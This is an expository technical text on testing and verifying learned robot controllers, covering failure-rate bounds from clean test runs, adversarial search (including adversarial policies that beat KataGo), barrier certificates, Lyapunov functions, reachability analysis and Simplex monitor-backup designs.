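A rule that an agent discovers separately is even weaker evidence about a network. Garnier and colleagues compared their cylinder-jet rule with two neural networks on the same 400 flow states, with actions between −1 and 1. On average, the rule's action differed from that of the PPO network by 0.29 and from that of a network trained with soft actor-critic by 0.34, while the two networks differed from each other by 0.17. The PPO network came within 0.05 of the rule on only 22% of states. Garnier and colleagues still suggest that the rule and the PPO network rely on compatible mechanisms,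 because their actions were closer once the flow had settled into a regular pattern.

Their own longer test, which ran all three controllers for 400 steps instead of the usual 80, makes this hard to accept. The PPO network was closer to the rule on individual actions than the soft actor-critic network was, but it became unstable soon after step 80. The rule and the soft actor-critic network stayed stable to the end.

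## What can tests and proofs establish about a learned controller?

The cylinder-jet network that became unstable soon after step 80 would have passed any number of 80-step tests. Tests provide evidence only about the kinds of runs they include, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many runs there were and how the testers chose them. A proof can cover every run, including untested ones, but only for a mathematical model of the machine.

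### How much is a clean record worth?

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 240 clean runs the bound is about 1.2%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. One failure in the 3,000 runs would raise it to about 0.16%.

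Hardware tests are usually much shorter. The acrobot controller that succeeded in all ten attempts on the real machine could, by this standard, still fail up to 26% of the time. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure, or nearly six years of testing at one minute per run. That many runs are practical only in a simulator, and the bound then applies to the simulator rather than to the hardware.

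The formula also assumes that nobody used the test to pick the controller. If 20 controllers each fail in 1.2% of runs, about one of them will complete 240 runs without failing, by luck. A team that picks that controller needs fresh runs to measure its failure rate. The runs should also be a random sample. The plume trackers' 240 runs per setting covered a fixed grid of starting conditions, so even a perfect score would not strictly have justified the 1.2% bound.

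More importantly, the bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If a robot always slips on wet floors and one test run in 2,000 has a wet floor, the robot has about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Its bound would then be 0.1%, which is correct, since its true failure rate in the test conditions is 0.05%. But the robot would fail every time in a building where the floors are always wet.

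Random testing can therefore miss a strategy because its trigger is rare or because the test counts it as a success. The tokamak controller that strained the coils would have shown no failures in any test that scored only the plasma.

### Searching for failures

Engineers can also look for failures deliberately. They define a safety margin $m(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative when something has gone wrong. An optimiser then varies the starting state $s_0$ and the disturbances $d$ to make the smallest margin in a run as low as possible:

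$$\min_{s_0,\,d}\;\min_t\; m(s_t)$$

Random testing counts a near miss as a pass, but an optimiser can use the near miss to choose what to test next. A negative score means the controller definitely failed, at least in the simulator. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because the search may have got stuck.

A good guess about where to start a simulation is sometimes enough to show that a controller fails. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four software tools analysed 12 simulated systems with neural-network controllers. One was a simplified airplane in which six variables could start anywhere between 0 and 1. A tool called JuliaReach started all six at 1, and the airplane left its permitted range within 0.7 seconds of simulated time. The analysis took about two seconds of computing time. If a controller failed only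 when all six variables started in the top tenth of their ranges, random starts would find a failure about once in a million runs.

Another of the systems chooses disturbances in a similar way. A set of small networks advises a pilot once a second on how to avoid another aircraft about 130 feet below, and the pilot can follow the advice with various accelerations. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. They came too close for two of four starting rates of descent when the simulated pilot always picked the middle acceleration, and for three when the pilot always picked the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together.

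Only the third failure, at 22.5 feet per second, is informative. At the fastest descent, 28.5 feet per second, no controller could have passed, because even the strongest acceleration that any advice allows leaves the aircraft less than 98 feet apart after two seconds. The same is true for some starting heights at the second-fastest descent. Unless engineers check whether a test can be passed, they might blame a controller for failing an impossible one.

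The benefit of directed search over random testing may grow with the size of the task. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested card-playing agents by removing some of their legal moves. An adversary that chose which moves to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times the effect in a related game with 5,531 states. Card games are very different from robot control, but a larger game does give an adversary more places to look for a weakness.

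### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In the best-known search for failures, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to attack KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, so only the adversary learned.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then patched KataGo to prohibit early passing, and it won all 1,000 games against the same adversary. By the formula above, this puts its failure rate below 0.3%, but only against that adversary. When the researchers trained a second adversary, the patched program lost all 1,048 games it played against it without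 look-ahead.

The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until just before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo considered 4,096 positions per move (called visits), more than enough for superhuman play. At ten million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, even though it plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

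*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but a new one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, and the last adversary still won 42% of games at the same number of visits. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and an adversary won 78% of games against it. All three attacks again relied on rings of stones.

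The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, another new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding the attack. But learning to handle one kind of ring did not teach the network to handle the others.

One successful attack may reveal only a small part of a weakness. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI, KataGo's developer points out that an adversary has little pressure to find more exploits once it has one that works. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative called MADRID, which searches for difficult game situations without training an opponent. Its search rewards variety as well as success.

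The Go results would overestimate everyday failure rates for most machines, because wind and friction don't adapt to exploit a controller's weaknesses. However, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited KataGo's weaknesses before, though it had been in public use for about three years, so this is a good reason to doubt that heavy use will expose every blind spot. The results are more directly relevant to racing drones and cars, which share their surroundings with others who can adapt.

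### Barrier certificates

A proof of safety has to cover every possible run at once. Write the machine and its controller together as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

1. $B(s) \le 0$ for every state in which a run can start.
2. $B(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
3. $B(f(s)) \le B(s)$ for every state.

A run starts with $B$ at or below zero, and by the third condition $B$ cannot rise at any step. Every unsafe state has a positive $B$, so the run can never reach one.

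The example from Proctor and colleagues, $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$ with $u_t = -x_t$, is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose runs start between −1 and 1, and any state with $|x| \ge 2$ is unsafe. Then $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ is a barrier certificate because it is at most zero on the starting range, is at least 3 on the unsafe states, and never increases during a run. It never increases because $x$ halves at every step, which changes $B$ from $x^2 - 1$ to $x^2/4 - 1$.

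Now suppose the motor cannot supply more than 0.4. Starting from 1, $x$ becomes 1.1, 1.25, 1.48, 1.81 and then 2.32, which is unsafe. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes a stronger motor.

For more complicated machines, $B$ is often a second neural network. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) describes the usual loop: train a candidate, use a verifier to look for states that break the conditions, and add those states to the training data. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists. To do this, the verifier bounds the networks' outputs over whole boxes of states, and splits a box when the bounds are too loose. The number of boxes can grow enormously. Cutting each of 12 variables into ten intervals gives a trillion boxes. Readable controllers with only a few terms are easier to bound.

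Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, avoid this growth for monotone systems, in which raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. They also require that raising the variables of an unsafe state never makes it safe, as with traffic density above a limit. It is then enough to check each box at its highest and lowest corners. They certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators with 13,666 simulator queries in about 13 minutes. The two methods they compared with this one either failed to converge or ran out of memory on all the large systems. (Their third condition is slightly weaker: $B$ may rise, as long as it does not cross a fixed threshold.)

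Swinging breaks the monotone order because, if two pendulums start from rest, the one that begins further to the right will be further to the left half a swing later. The shortcut therefore does not apply directly to the acrobot or to a walking leg. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their traffic and oscillator examples are already monotone. For control tasks, they train the controller together with its certificate, so the method does not certify a controller already trained by reinforcement learning.

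### Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate shows that a machine avoids danger, but not that it reaches its target. To show that it does, engineers use a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases whenever the machine is away from the target. $V$ behaves like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl that has no other dips. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine ends up at the target.

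Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together. Proofs took about four seconds for systems with two state variables and 21 hours for a cart-pole, which has four. For a two-dimensional quadrotor model with six, they could prove only that the quadrotor never leaves a certain region, which took 58 hours. These proofs exclude a small area around the target, where the learned function does not meet the required conditions, so they show that the cart-pole gets close to its target but not that it reaches it exactly.

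For a 12-variable quadrotor, they had to rely on tests. More than a million simulated runs all reached the target, which bounds the failure rate at about three per million for starts drawn in the same way. But a directed search could often find states where $V$ was not falling. A run can reach its target even if $V$ rises briefly, so these states do not necessarily lead to failure. However, as long as they exist, $V$ does not prove that the controller works.

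### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts with the set of possible initial states, calculates a set certain to contain every state the machine could be in a moment later, and repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the machine is safe for the period they cover.

The calculated sets have to be slightly too large, and the excess builds up over time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of drug dosing, notes that this limits the method to finite periods, whereas a barrier certificate has no time limit.

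The largest systems in the competition described by Sasaki and colleagues have 12 state variables. Two tools proved that a simulated quadrotor would climb to a target height and hold it within a five-second period. One took 33 seconds of computing, and the other took 58 minutes and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after its team made the starting range 100 times narrower in each of six variables, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

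Few of these proofs concern emergent strategies, because most of the networks learned by copying an existing controller. The report identifies reinforcement learning as the training method for only two of the 12 systems. In one, a spacecraft has to approach another within a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. The system has only four state variables, and simulated runs looked safe, but no tool could prove it safe over the full range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the form of the speed limit.

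The other system, a robot that drives around an obstacle, is more encouraging. It had two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first learned from single states, as is usual, and the second from sets of nearby states. One tool took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Designers can therefore make a proof much easier by planning for it during training.

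### What do the proofs assume?

The largest results rest on quite different assumptions:

| Source | System | What the proof establishes | Assumptions about dynamics and sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alavi and colleagues | 13,659 oscillators | Never enters an unsafe state | Monotone dynamics, a correct simulator, exact knowledge of the state |
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole, 4 variables | Ends up close to the target | Correct equations, exact knowledge of the state |
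| Li and colleagues | Flat quadrotor, 6 variables | Never leaves a certain region | Correct equations, exact knowledge of the state |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Quadrotor, 12 variables | Reaches and holds a height over 5 seconds | Correct equations, exact state readings every 0.1 seconds |

Exact knowledge of the state is a big assumption for a robot. The competition's controllers have at most 12 inputs, while the drone that learned to watch the gates received 12,288 numbers with each camera image. A proof about the drone's flight would also need a model of how the world produces those images.

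The equations may be approximations. One test from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the original equations with a small neural network trained to imitate a quadrotor's physics, because this makes the calculation easier. A proof then applies to the imitation, and would extend to the original equations only if someone also bounded the difference between the two.

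Some proofs include disturbances, but these can be tiny. The quadrotor example in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows for wind that changes the drone's sideways acceleration by at most 0.003, about 0.03% of gravity if the units are metric. The drone must also stay within 0.4 metres of the centre horizontally. A result under these conditions is little evidence of how the drone would handle a gust outdoors.

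A proof can also depend on how often the controller updates its command. Three tools in the competition verified a pendulum controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool can only model a controller that responds continuously, and under that assumption the same controller failed. If an engineer ran the network on a faster computer so that it updated more often, the proof would no longer apply, even though the engineer would probably expect the controller to do better.

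A proof has a major advantage over both kinds of testing: within its assumptions, it covers even strategies that nobody has noticed, because it does not depend on knowing how the controller works. But it covers only the property that someone wrote down. A proof that hide-and-seek players stay inside the arena would still hold while they surfed on boxes, and would not reveal the surfing. A failed proof attempt can reveal more if it produces a counterexample. In the early version without outer walls, a counterexample to the same property might have shown the hiders running away with a wall.

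### A monitor and a backup

When a learned controller is too complicated to verify, engineers can verify a simpler backup controller. A monitor checks each action before the machine carries it out. If the backup could still keep the machine safe after that action, the monitor allows it. Otherwise, the backup takes over. This arrangement is called a Simplex architecture.

The guarantee uses the same step-by-step argument as a barrier certificate. The machine starts in a state that the backup can handle, and every action that the monitor allows or the backup takes leads to another such state. The guarantee therefore holds whatever actions the learned controller proposes, including ones its designers never thought of.

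The cost is that the machine can use only states from which the backup can recover. Take the cart that needs 2 time units to travel a distance of 1 and stop, with acceleration and braking of at most 1. Suppose the track is sometimes slippery, so the engineers have verified the backup only for a braking strength of $b = \tfrac12$. With a distance $d$ left to go, the monitor must then keep the speed below

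$$v = \sqrt{2bd} = \sqrt{d}$$

The fastest permitted trip accelerates for 0.82 time units and brakes gently for 1.63. Even when the track is dry, it takes 2.45 time units, 22% longer than the fastest unrestricted trip. If we assumed stronger braking, the delay would be shorter, but the guarantee would fail on a slippery track.

In other tasks, a monitor could rule out the strategy. A backup that can only balance an acrobot near the top cannot recover from the fast swings that get it there, so the monitor would have to block pumping. To allow pumping, the designers would need a backup that can also bring a swinging acrobot safely to rest. A controller trained without the monitor may also perform badly when its actions are replaced, so it makes sense to include the monitor in training.

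Another option is to check in advance that the network chooses only safe actions. *Vancomycert* describes VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a control envelope, which is a proven rule for which actions are safe in each state. If a verifier can show that the network always follows this rule, the rule's safety guarantee applies to the network without a time limit. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance. Checking in advance avoids interruptions during operation but, unlike a monitor, requires a proof about the whole network.

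A monitor also records when the backup takes over. If the backup repeatedly takes over in the same situation, the learned controller is doing something there that its designers did not allow for, and they can look through those recordings for a strategy they missed.
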